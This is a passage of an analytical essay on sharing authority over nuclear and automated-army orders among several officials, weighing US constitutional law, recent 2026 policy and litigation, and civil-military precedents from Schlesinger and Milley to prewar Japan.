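The distinction between first and second use is hardest to apply before any weapon has landed. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. A president who believed one would regard a launch as second use, so a rule limited to first use would not prevent the mistake. The statute that Jonas and McWhorter drafted goes further by letting the president act alone on "convincing evidence" that an enemy plans an immediate nuclear attack, without specifying who must find the evidence convincing. Stone had warned of the same weakness in 1984, saying that a president might use a supposed need to forestall an attack as a loophole.

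Gronlund and colleagues' proposal covers every use of nuclear weapons because they think a war room that can reach the president can usually reach two other people as well. If it cannot, the president and one other person could decide, or the president alone. This keeps retaliation possible after a surprise attack. But as with any rule that requires fewer approvals when keyholders are missing, a president could gain more control by arranging for the others to be out of reach. O'Hanlon accepts that approval may take longer than a missile's flight, since enough American weapons would survive for the United States to retaliate later.

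### Jonas and McWhorter's objections to outsiders

Jonas and McWhorter reject sharing control with members of Congress, partly on constitutional grounds. They also argue that partisanship could cause gridlock and that legislators might leak information.

A single Speaker could refuse to approve a first strike but could not be gridlocked, and a refusal would mean that no nuclear war begins. Refusal would do harm if a first strike were justified and the Speaker blocked it for party advantage. Jonas and McWhorter cite the general state of American politics but no military emergency in which congressional leaders behaved this way. Krepon writes that Congress has backed the executive every time the executive sought support for war-making powers. This slightly overstates the record, because Congress never voted on President Obama's 2013 request to strike Syria. Still, legislators may be more likely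 to approve too readily than to obstruct.

Consulting all 535 members of Congress would create a serious risk of leaks, but adding the Speaker to a conference that already includes the Pentagon's leaders and their staffs would add little to that risk. Krepon has a better objection to a public vote, which is that an enemy who saw one coming might conclude that an attack was near and strike first. Stone's committee could avoid this problem by meeting in secret.

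Jonas and McWhorter are right that judges have no military training. O'Hanlon would ask the justices a question closer to their ordinary work, but they would have to rely on the administration's account of the facts. Jonas and McWhorter add that the Court takes months rather than minutes to act. But two justices with a secure telephone could answer much faster than the full Court, and Jonas and McWhorter themselves would require concurrence even for a strike that a president had considered for weeks. Recusal is a harder problem. Justices who had approved a strike would have to withdraw from any lawsuit about it, so if two had approved it, only seven could hear the case.

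Jonas and McWhorter instead choose the vice president and a member of the president's cabinet. Both are easy to reach, accustomed to secrecy and familiar with the war plans. They are also the people most likely to agree with the president already, so requiring their consent may add no further constraint, which veto-player theory calls absorption. The vice president is nationally elected, but this adds little independence because Americans vote for the president and vice president on a single ticket. Jonas and McWhorter write that a president should not be able to dismiss an official for refusing consent, but their draft statute omits this protection.

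Jonas and McWhorter also expect that senior officials would not act as "yes-men" because the decision is so serious. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt this. On April 7, during the war with Iran, President Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), Vice President Vance suggested that the United States could use nuclear weapons. Vance would have been one of only two checks under Jonas and McWhorter's plan, though we can't tell from a public threat how he would have voted on a real order.

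A similar doubt applies to the attorney general's role in Betts and Waxman's proposal. In Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once led the Justice Department office that gives such legal advice, seriously doubts that a legal objection would stop a nuclear order now. He recalls that government lawyers approved strikes on boats after the president determined that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The lawyers seem to have accepted the White House's version of the facts.

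### The case for leaving the president alone

Whitlark would leave control with the president alone. An enemy has to believe that American weapons will work whenever the president needs them, and she fears that delay or refusal by Congress would destroy that belief. Allies who doubted American protection might then build their own nuclear weapons. She thinks that requiring the consent of even two cabinet members could cause a dangerous delay, and that the Pentagon and its lawyers already have enough influence through their advice. She would rather teach leaders about nuclear strategy, have them practise decisions, and require officials to discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime. Congress could also refuse to pay for new weapons until the president discussed war plans with it.

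Her argument is persuasive for retaliation, which most of the proposals already leave to the president. For first use, its strength depends on how much the threat of a nuclear strike deters a conventional attack on an ally, and on whether the enemy would expect the others who share control to refuse. Betts and Waxman think a check could make a justified first strike more dependable, because officers would be less inclined to doubt the order, but neither their view nor hers has been tested.

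Whitlark relies on the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet remove an unfit president's powers. Wellerstein replies that this process is slow and does not fit the case that worries him more, a sane president with a bad idea and a few supportive advisers.

### Other nuclear powers

Other countries' arrangements are harder to compare because their governments keep the details secret. In *Pressing the Button*, an article for War on the Rocks, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) found no single national model. Many countries give an important role to a civilian defense chief or the head of the general staff, though that role is often unclear. Almost all countries claim some form of two-person rule, but such a rule can cover the crews who handle the weapons without requiring a second person to agree to their use, as in the United States.

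Russia's president, defense minister and chief of the general staff each reportedly have a briefcase for nuclear command. Outsiders do not know for certain whether the president needs a signal from either of the other two, or whether their briefcases are backups in case the president is killed. India announced in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorize nuclear use, but has not published a voting rule. The council's other members may be able to veto a strike or may only advise.

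Stone quotes the British government as stating that the final decision to use nuclear weapons rests "solely with the British Prime Minister", who would consult the cabinet and the monarch if time allowed. Anderson describes a British rule for when a prime minister is assassinated, but it only replaces the sole decision-maker and does not restrain the new one.

Pakistan has recently moved towards concentrating control of its nuclear weapons. Its National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, brought together civilian leaders and the heads of the armed services. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment created the post of chief of defence forces, which the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also holds. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), the new post gives him primacy over the air force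 and navy chiefs, previously his equals, and full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. South Asian Voices reports that the amendment also abolished the separate post of chairman of the joint chiefs. A new commander, an army general, oversees nuclear command and reports through the army, according to *Pakistan Army*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the prime minister can reappoint this general on Munir's recommendation and that no court can hear a challenge to the appointment.

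*There is now only one power czar in Pakistan* (2025), an article in the Indian magazine The Week, suggests that Munir has taken over the Authority's former role. This goes beyond the better evidence, which concerns control of the stockpile and not the authority to order its use. But even if every member of the Authority has kept a seat, the service chiefs are no longer independent of one another, because one of them commands the rest.

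### From nuclear launch to automated armies

A nuclear launch is a single order with enormous consequences, and no president has given one since 1945. An automated army would need many small orders every day, and the key holders would mostly cover these with standing authorizations. They would need time to read the authorizations and staff who understood them. Time and staff matter less for a yes-or-no decision on a nuclear strike.

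Many conventional steps are also reversible. Key holders can let machines move to a border and order them back the next day, so a hasty approval does less harm if they keep the power to stop the operation. The main reason for exempting second use is weaker for conventional forces, because Stone's point about conventional wars applies to most decisions about an army, and defense against incoming missiles or drones can proceed under a standing authorization.

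The largest difference is that a government can use an automated army at home, for example to occupy the legislature, which it could not do with nuclear missiles. The nuclear proposals mainly guard against a president who is rash, ill, drunk or mistaken. The president's close colleagues may be quite good at catching such failures, because they would suffer in a nuclear war too. They are a much poorer safeguard against a president who calmly plans a coup and can offer them places in the new government. Krepon's requirement that holders have the president's confidence would then be a disadvantage. The opposition members of Stone's committee, or a Speaker from the other party, would have more reason to refuse, because they would probably lose their offices in a coup.

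## Does the US Constitution allow holders outside the executive?

Under the US Constitution, members of Congress almost certainly cannot hold a binding share of command, and sitting judges probably cannot approve individual orders. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether Congress could make the president obtain the agreement of other executive officers, and the question remains open. Congress has clearer authority to decide which weapons to buy, but that power would not support every arrangement of keys.

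### The war powers and Jackson's three categories

Article II makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy". Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy, call out the militia and make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". In *The Federalist 69*, Alexander Hamilton compared the president to a first general and admiral, and contrasted him with the British king, who could also declare war and raise and regulate the forces. The Constitution's text leaves open which prevails when a president's order conflicts with a rule Congress has made.

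Lawyers usually start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from interrupting the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's authorization. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
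2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer depends on circumstances.
3. The president acts against Congress's will. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

If Congress required several signatures on military orders and a president told engineers to bypass them, the dispute would fall into Jackson's third category. The outcome would depend on whether the president alone may decide who approves an order. Jackson left this open, writing that Congress's power to make rules for the forces might reach command functions "to some unknown extent". He was more definite about power at home, denying that the title of commander in chief gave the president command of the country and its inhabitants.

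### May Congress regulate tactics?

Defenders of exclusive presidential command argue that Congress may decide whether the country fights but not how. The Supreme Court wrote in *Fleming v. Page* (1850) that the president may use the forces in whatever way seems most effective. Four justices wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". After September 11, 2001, the Justice Department claimed that Congress could not even regulate detention and interrogation, because they resembled battlefield tactics. Deeks and Waxman (2023) recount in *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* that the department later retreated from this position.

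The law professors David Barron and Marty Lederman argued the opposite in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, a two-part history from 2008. They found that Congress had regulated the conduct of war since the founding, and that presidents rarely claimed a right to ignore such laws before the mid-twentieth century. For example, during an early, limited naval war with France, Congress authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, but the administration told captains to also seize ships coming from those ports. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court ruled that a captain who had obeyed this order was liable for damages.

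Congress has continued to set such limits. In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), Rudesill, a law professor who wants Congress to regulate nuclear use, lists laws that ban torture, ban stationing troops at polling places and generally bar federal forces from law enforcement. Deeks and Waxman agree that claims of exclusive power over tactics are often overstated. But they found only one law that restricted a president's use of an existing weapon, the anti-personnel mine, and Congress repealed it before it changed anything.

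Most of these laws limit what the forces may do, but a command key would also limit who can order them to do it. Even defenders of Congress's power are cautious about that kind of limit. Rudesill cites Barron and Lederman for the view that a statute may not give a subordinate the final decision in place of the president.

This rules out a plain 3-of-5 threshold, because any three of the other four holders could command the forces without the president. An American rule would have to require the president's signature as well as others. As calculated earlier, requiring the president plus any two of the four other holders lets a plotting president succeed 5.2% of the time. Requiring three of the four would cut this to 0.37%, but would block 14.7% of justified orders.

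Congress's case is strongest for operations inside the country, which are also the operations a coup would need. The Constitution gives Congress express power over the militia, Congress has long restricted domestic use of the army, and Jackson's opinion supports its position.

### Members of Congress

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto. Immigration law had allowed either house of Congress to cancel the attorney general's decision to let a deportable person stay. The House had used this power against Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya whose visa had expired. The Court held that both houses must pass any measure that changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress, and must present it to the president. A Speaker who refused to sign a military order would block the executive without either step.

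In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not execute laws itself or through an officer it can remove. Congress had told the comptroller general, whom it could remove, to specify deficit-reducing budget cuts that the president then had to make. Congress therefore could not give a key share to an officer it can remove instead of a sitting member.

The closest parallel to a command key is the veto that members of Congress once held over major decisions at Washington's two federal airports. In 1986 Congress agreed to transfer control of the airports to a regional authority, on condition that the authority set up a review board of nine members of Congress. They served nominally as individuals representing the airports' users, and could veto major decisions but not run the airports. The Supreme Court struck down the board in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority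 v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). The Court held that agents of Congress could not exercise the veto if it was executive power, and had to follow the procedure in *Chadha* if it was legislative.

Members of Congress also may not hold another federal office while they serve. If a court decided that a share of command was an office, a legislator who held one would have to give it up or leave Congress.

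Supporters of the Federation of American Scientists' plan for a congressional committee on nuclear first use thought it could survive these objections. Rudesill notes that one of them, Charles Tiefer, distinguished *Chadha* as a domestic case. That distinction would not help with orders to use the army at home. Supporters could also argue that if Congress may prohibit first use entirely, letting a committee relax the prohibition is a smaller step. But Congress could have forbidden the attorney general to suspend any deportation, and in *Chadha* the Court still did not let one house decide case by case.

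Congress as a whole could still have something like a share. A statute could prohibit a class of operations until Congress passed another law approving them, as the Markey–Lieu bill would do for nuclear first use. This satisfies *Chadha* because both houses would vote on the law and the president could approve or veto it. An official would then have to add Congress's signature to the order. Under *Bowsher*, that official could not be someone Congress can remove, so it would probably be an executive officer, and the president might pressure that officer to sign without a law.

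### Judges

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", meaning disputes between parties with something at stake. In 1793 the justices declined to advise President Washington on legal questions about American neutrality. A commander who asked a court to approve an attack would also be making a request with no opposing party present. Judges do act on some requests of this kind, such as applications for search warrants and surveillance court orders. A 1792 law also required notice from a judge before the president could call out the militia to enforce federal law.

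Judges can sometimes take on other public work as individuals. *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) upheld the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for criminal sentences. At least three of its seven voting members then had to be federal judges. The Court emphasized that the judges did not sit as a court and that sentencing was close to the judiciary's own work. It also warned that outside service must not undermine the integrity of the judiciary.

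A panel of judges that approved military orders would be much harder to defend under *Mistretta*. The work is far from ordinary judging, and a judge's own court might later hear a lawsuit about the operation. The president could remove a judge from the Sentencing Commission for good cause, though not from the bench. A judge who held a share of a command key on similar terms could lose that role while remaining a judge. Former judges could serve without most of these problems, but they would legally be executive officers.

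### Executive officers whose agreement the president needs

The Constitution lets the president require written opinions from the heads of departments, but it requires the Senate's consent for treaties and appointments. This suggests that the drafters expected the president to consult department heads without needing their agreement. But the text does not expressly forbid Congress to require more than consultation when it makes rules for the armed forces.

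The executive branch has long claimed control over who performs military functions. In 1860 the attorney general told President Buchanan that the president could decide which officer should perform any particular duty. In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive, reviewed a bill to keep American troops from serving under United Nations control. It concluded that Congress may create the military's general framework but that the president alone chooses who exercises operational command.

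Congress has nevertheless made some military decisions depend on a subordinate of the president. Deeks and Waxman point to laws that prohibit troop withdrawals from South Korea, or transfers of prisoners from Guantánamo Bay, unless the secretary of defense certifies that certain conditions are met. This is close to a 2-of-2 threshold, but the president can dismiss a secretary who will not certify. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a federal trade commissioner, concerned Congress's power to prevent such dismissals.

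Rudesill's proposed Nuclear Forces Control Act would restrict the president's use of nuclear weapons without requiring anyone else's consent. A president could use them only in extreme circumstances, and only if either a nuclear attack was imminent or officials had carefully evaluated the alternatives and found that non-nuclear weapons would not succeed. "Imminent" would mean reasonably possible within 72 hours. Four senior officials would have to tell congressional leaders whenever they independently judged an attack imminent. If the National Security Council began to consider nuclear use, the vice president would have to report this within 48 hours. The president would have to report a written finding that the conditions were met, before the strike if time allowed. Anyone who knowingly helped carry out an order that broke the rules could go to prison for up to five years.

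Rudesill says that this does not create a "second key" for national leaders. The reports are meant to make officials ask whether they could honestly defend the order, and to give them legal grounds to refuse it. That makes the bill easier to defend in court, but it would work much less well for an automated army, because it depends on subordinates who have a conscience and fear prison, and machines would replace many of them.

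As a stronger option, Rudesill suggests requiring the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence to certify that an attack is imminent. The president would need only one of the two, which is a weaker check than naming the official in advance. O'Hanlon's proposal for Supreme Court justices has the same weakness. Rudesill expects objections even from lawyers who generally favour Congress, because the two officials could together block a use of force.

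### Writing the signatures into the budget

Congress could instead refuse to pay for armed machines that act on one signature. Deeks and Waxman discuss a similar approach in connection with a 2023 draft bill by Senator Markey and others, which would have prohibited spending federal money to use an autonomous system to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Deeks and Waxman think Congress would have a stronger case if it prohibited spending money to develop such a system. The dispute would then be more about which weapons the country should have, which is for Congress to decide, than about how a president may use existing ones.

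The same argument supports a law that funds only machines built to check several signatures. But Congress would have to specify who signs, and its power over spending does not remove the constitutional limits on that choice. In the airports case, Congress had made its review board a condition of transferring federal property, and the Court still rejected the condition. A requirement that a weapon's software check for the Speaker's signature would probably fail for the same reason. Requiring signatures from two officers in separate commands, both under the president, has a much better chance of being upheld.

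The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could serve as a partial model. It gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission rather than the military. The president could order the weapons transferred to the military, and the commission had no veto.

Emergencies make the design harder. Deeks and Waxman suggest that a president might have a constitutional right to override a restriction that endangered the nation's survival, and that engineers might struggle to build a system that follows this boundary exactly. Always requiring three signatures to use a weapon could stop a president from repelling an invasion, but adding an emergency override could let a president act alone by declaring an emergency. Separate thresholds for defense against foreign attack and for domestic deployments would reduce the problem.

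A signature requirement would be harder to evade than most laws about war. Deeks and Waxman expect that a president who disliked the nuclear bill would sign it but state that the executive would apply it only as far as the commander-in-chief power allowed. That statement would not unlock a machine that lacked the other signatures, although the president could still order the Pentagon to replace the software. Congress could not count on a judge to block that order. Rudesill notes that courts have dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress over military action on grounds such as lack of standing, which requires a sufficient personal injury.

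Congress has more leverage before it buys the machines than after. A president who wants an automated force needs Congress to fund it, and so has a reason to accept conditions. Once there is a force that needs only one signature to act, changing it by law requires either the president's approval or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### What would require an amendment

Giving individual legislators a binding share of command would almost certainly require a constitutional amendment, as would letting other officials command the forces without the president. Having sitting judges routinely approve orders would probably require one too, as would giving a veto over the president's orders to an executive officer whom the president could not dismiss. A president could agree to seek approval from any of these people, but could also withdraw the agreement. Rudesill points out that the Justice Department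 thinks a president may revoke an executive order orally and without telling the public.

An amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 states can block it. Rudesill considers an amendment the most durable solution but doubts one is possible in such a divided country.

### Military AI policy in late 2026

Current policy treats command as a matter for the executive. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of June 5, 2026, promises to speed up the use of AI while protecting "the constitutional chain of command". It defines that chain as the succession of individuals through whom authority passes to achieve a lawful objective. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum also revokes some Biden administration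 restrictions.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The directive therefore requires joint approval of the weapons, but not of orders to use them. All the approvers work for the president, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. That definition would also determine how many machines a signature law covered.

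Congress could make more durable rules in the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed a bill, but the Senate's version, which includes requirements for human supervision of autonomous weapons, had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers must agree on a text before it can become law.

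### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration has already confronted one outside party that could limit military AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop contract terms that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then excluded Claude from its supply chain as a national-security risk. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

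Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, relied partly on restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. This left the Pentagon unsure whether the system would work as needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term, not the company's support for regulating AI.

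In August a federal court in California had reached a different result about a parallel designation under another law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20.

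The June memorandum makes the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the forces depend on. That wording does not cover a legislator, a judge or a general. The objection that nobody elected Anthropic also would not apply to a key holder whom Congress had named by law.

The legal position would differ too. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under a 2018 statute, so on the majority's reading it acted with Congress's authorization, which is Jackson's first category. A president who bypassed a signature that Congress had required would be acting against Congress's will, which is the third. But the Pentagon also had a practical complaint that it could not be sure the system would work when ordered, and that complaint applies to any holder who is free to refuse.

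## Should senior military officers hold a share?

A senior officer understands military orders better than most other people who might hold a share, and the law already requires officers to refuse some orders. But a general who could veto an elected president would weaken civilian control, the principle that elected leaders decide how a country uses force. Supporters of a military share can point to two occasions when Pentagon leaders reportedly placed themselves between the forces and a president they distrusted.

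### Schlesinger in August 1974

President Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal on August 9, 1974. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a body of the country's top officers, had kept unusually close control over lines of command during Nixon's last days in office. According to a summary in Ultimate70s' *Saturday August 24, 1974* (1974), a senior Pentagon official told the paper that they aimed to stop the White House from sending unauthorized orders to military units. Schlesinger made the decision in consultation with General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

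The story came from Schlesinger himself. *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, recounts that President Ford was stunned to learn that his defense secretary had told reporters about it at a luncheon. Ford thought that even to suggest commanders might join in illegal action was "to stab our armed forces in the back".

No written order has come to light. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the story because no document or other official supports it. It describes three messages sent to commanders at the time. Brown's message of August 8 asked for more vigilance. The two sent under Schlesinger's name the next day passed on Ford's thanks to the forces and promised Ford their loyalty. General Bruce Palmer, who had led one of the commands, later said he found Schlesinger's message insulting to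 people in uniform.

The official history accepts that Schlesinger gave the instruction, but it relies on Ford's memoir, a 1991 interview with Schlesinger and an earlier Pentagon history, and cites no order from 1974. Taylor, writing for the popular site Warfare History Network, says Brown later confirmed the story, but the remark he quotes is mainly about routine procedure. Brown said a president could not normally get an order to the troops without the Pentagon's knowledge, because such orders pass through a command center there. Schlesinger may well have spoken to Brown, and a conversation would leave no document, but there is little evidence that commanders in the field ever heard of the instruction.

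Even if the story is true, it is a weak precedent for giving generals a share. Schlesinger was a civilian, and the president's orders to the forces normally went through him. In the 1991 interview he said he had told officers to send him any White House order that bypassed him instead of acting on it. In that version he was only enforcing the normal chain of command. The 1974 newspaper reports suggested that the chiefs were to avoid acting without his approval, which would have given him something like a veto. In both versions the officers helped a civilian check the president and had no veto of their own.

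### Milley in January 2021

General Mark Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the last weeks of President Trump's first term. The chairman is the president's chief military adviser, and the law forbids him to command any forces. On January 8, 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley because she feared Trump might start a war or use nuclear weapons.

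According to Rudesill in Just Security (2022), Milley then reportedly told officers in the Pentagon's war room to consult him before they transmitted any presidential order. He and the other chiefs also reportedly planned to resign one after another if Trump ignored their advice and gave illegal or reckless orders. *Peril* (2021), a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, adds that Milley asked each officer in turn to confirm that the procedure included him.

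Milley gave a milder account to the Senate Armed Services Committee that September. He testified that he had held a short meeting with his staff to review the launch procedures and had told the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to change the process or enter the chain of command. He said he was part of a "chain of communication", because presidential and Pentagon directives give the chairman a role in informing the president before a launch.

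Milley also faced questions about two calls to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on October 30, 2020, and January 8, 2021. Woodward and Costa report that Milley promised to warn Li before any American attack. Milley testified that intelligence showed the Chinese feared an attack, that he was certain Trump did not intend one, and that he had coordinated the calls with the defense secretaries' staffs. Miller said he had never authorized the January call. Both men could be telling the truth if Miller's staff knew about the call and Miller did not.

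The accounts of the meeting differ on whether an order would have gone out without Milley. He was doing his job as an adviser if he only reminded officers to include him in the conference before a launch, but he gave himself at least a temporary veto if they were to delay a valid order until he had seen it. Outsiders cannot tell which version is closer to the official procedure, because the directives are secret and, as Rudesill points out, the president can change them at any time without telling anyone.

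Trump never gave such an order, and no evidence has emerged that Nixon tried to use the forces to stay in office. The informal military check that supporters cite has therefore never had to stop anything. Its main benefit would probably have been delay. Rudesill thinks officials who learned of an order in time could have tried to change the president's mind, or refused to pass the order on and been fired, giving others time to intervene. A share would make that delay reliable, because the weapons would not act until the order was signed.

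### What officers may already refuse

The legal duty to refuse illegal orders is much better established than either episode. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, explained it at a 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Military law requires service members to follow legal orders, and to question and ultimately refuse illegal ones. This also applies to nuclear orders from the president.

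Kehler placed most of the responsibility on senior leaders. He said that he, the defense secretary, the chairman and other leaders had to resolve any legal doubts for the missile and submarine crews, who needed complete confidence that someone had done so. When a senator asked what would happen if Kehler told a president he was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he did not know.

The duty to disobey is also narrow. Rudesill notes that the law presumes presidential orders to be legal and lets soldiers disobey only those that are plainly illegal. An order that would look doubtful on careful study might not look plainly illegal in a crisis, especially one the president had manufactured.

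Under today's rules, an officer has to obey an order unless it is clearly illegal. An officer who held a share would instead have to be satisfied with the order before signing it. This would protect against orders with a thin legal excuse, which is the kind a competent plotter would write, but it would also let an officer block many lawful orders because of doubts alone.

### Huntington and Feaver on obedience

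The standard case against a military veto comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he argued that civilians control an army best by making it professional. Officers run military affairs with little interference, and in return they stay out of politics and carry out decisions they dislike. He called this objective control. Under subjective control, a party or social group secures the army's loyalty by bringing officers over to its side.

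Huntington applied a strict rule of obedience even to the German generals of the late 1930s, many of whom thought that Hitler's foreign policy would ruin the country. He held that their professional duty was still to carry it out, because soldiers have no business deciding questions of war and peace. Few readers now find this comfortable, and it shows how much such a rule requires of officers.

Huntington treated illegal orders differently. If a political leader admits that an order is illegal, the officer may refuse. If the leader insists that it is legal, the officer should accept the courts' decision. When there is no time for a court to rule, or the courts were set up unlawfully, officers can only study the law and decide for themselves. His theory therefore leaves room for a share that concerns legality, but hardly any for one that lets a general judge policy.

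The political scientist Peter Feaver doubts that professional officers obey as readily as Huntington hoped. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he treats civilians as employers and officers as employees who may "shirk", by which he means pursuing their own preferences through delay, leaks or inflated estimates of what an operation would cost. Civilians therefore have to monitor officers and punish them. In a simplified version of his model, an officer shirks when

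gain from shirking > P(caught) × P(punished if caught) × cost of punishment

Suppose the officer gains 10 by shirking and would lose 30 if punished. If the officer has a one-half chance of being caught and, once caught, a one-half chance of being punished, the expected loss is 7.5, so the officer shirks. If closer monitoring makes detection certain, the expected loss rises to 15 and the officer obeys.

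If senior officers held a key share, their refusals would be visible but lawful, so they would expect no punishment for them. An officer who disliked an order would then have a reason to veto it openly instead of secretly dragging their feet. The public might prefer this, since it could see who had refused, but civilians would lose the threat of punishment, their usual means of getting reluctant officers to comply. Feaver insists that civilians have a right to be wrong, meaning that officers should carry out even a foolish policy if it is lawful.

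Feaver testified beside Kehler in 2017 that proposals to have cabinet officials certify launch orders were worth considering, but he warned that they raised constitutional questions about usurping the president's authority. The objection is stronger against giving a general a share, because generals are unelected and are supposed to be subordinate to the president.

Milley took much the same view of his own role. When a senator asked why he had not resigned after President Biden rejected his advice on Afghanistan, he replied that the country does not want generals deciding which orders to accept. He was talking about policy, so his answer is consistent with a duty to refuse illegal orders.

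### How Japan's army brought down governments

The most serious warning comes from Japan, where a rule about appointments gave the army and navy each a veto over the government. From 1900, the army and navy ministers had to be generals or admirals on active duty. A prime minister could not form or keep a cabinet without both ministers, and in practice each service decided which of its officers could serve.

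In 1912 the Japanese army wanted two new divisions for Korea, which Japan had annexed two years earlier. Prime Minister Saionji Kinmochi's cabinet refused to pay for them. The army minister, Uehara Yūsaku, resigned in December, the army would not supply a successor, and the government fell. When Katsura Tarō tried to form the next one, the navy refused to provide a minister until the emperor intervened. Public protests soon drove Katsura from office.

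In 1913 a new Japanese government opened the posts of army and navy minister to retired and reserve officers. This weakened the military's veto over cabinets because a prime minister could now look outside the active ranks, though in practice the services kept supplying active officers. The rule requiring active officers returned in 1936, a few months after young officers had killed several leading politicians in a failed coup. The next year the army stopped Ugaki Kazushige, a retired general who had cut its size in the 1920s, from becoming prime minister by refusing to supply a minister.

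The army used the rule again in July 1940. Prime Minister Yonai Mitsumasa, an admiral, opposed the alliance with Germany that army leaders wanted. Army Minister Hata Shunroku resigned, the army again offered no successor, and Yonai's cabinet fell. His successor, Konoe Fumimaro, signed the alliance with Germany and Italy in September.

The rule was one of several causes of military domination in Japan. The two general staffs also answered directly to the emperor on operations, and fear of assassination made civilians cautious. But the rule shows that even a narrow formal power can matter a great deal. It only set a qualification for two posts, yet the army used it to bargain over budgets and then over the country's alliances.

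A general with a command-key share would have less power in one respect than officers had under the Japanese system, because refusing to sign would block an order and leave the government in office. But two features of that system could easily reappear. If the rule requires the military signature, the armed forces can withhold it until they win an unrelated concession. If officers choose who holds the share, or if a vacancy counts as a refusal, they can do the same by leaving the post empty. A military share is much safer if civilians choose its holder, a named deputy takes over at once when the post falls vacant, and the other holders can reach the threshold without it.

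### The dispute over illegal orders since 2025

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this sedition. One of the six was Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth censured him for counselling disobedience, began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pay, and threatened him with prosecution.

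Kelly sued a week later, and on February 12 a federal judge granted him a preliminary injunction, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon action against Mark Kelly over illegal orders video* (2026). By then the Justice Department had also tried and failed to get an indictment, according to a headline in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank* (2026). Service members have weaker free-speech rights because armed forces depend on obedience, and Hegseth mainly argued that the same principle applied to a retired officer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). Judge Richard Leon emphasized that no earlier case had dealt with the speech of retired service members.

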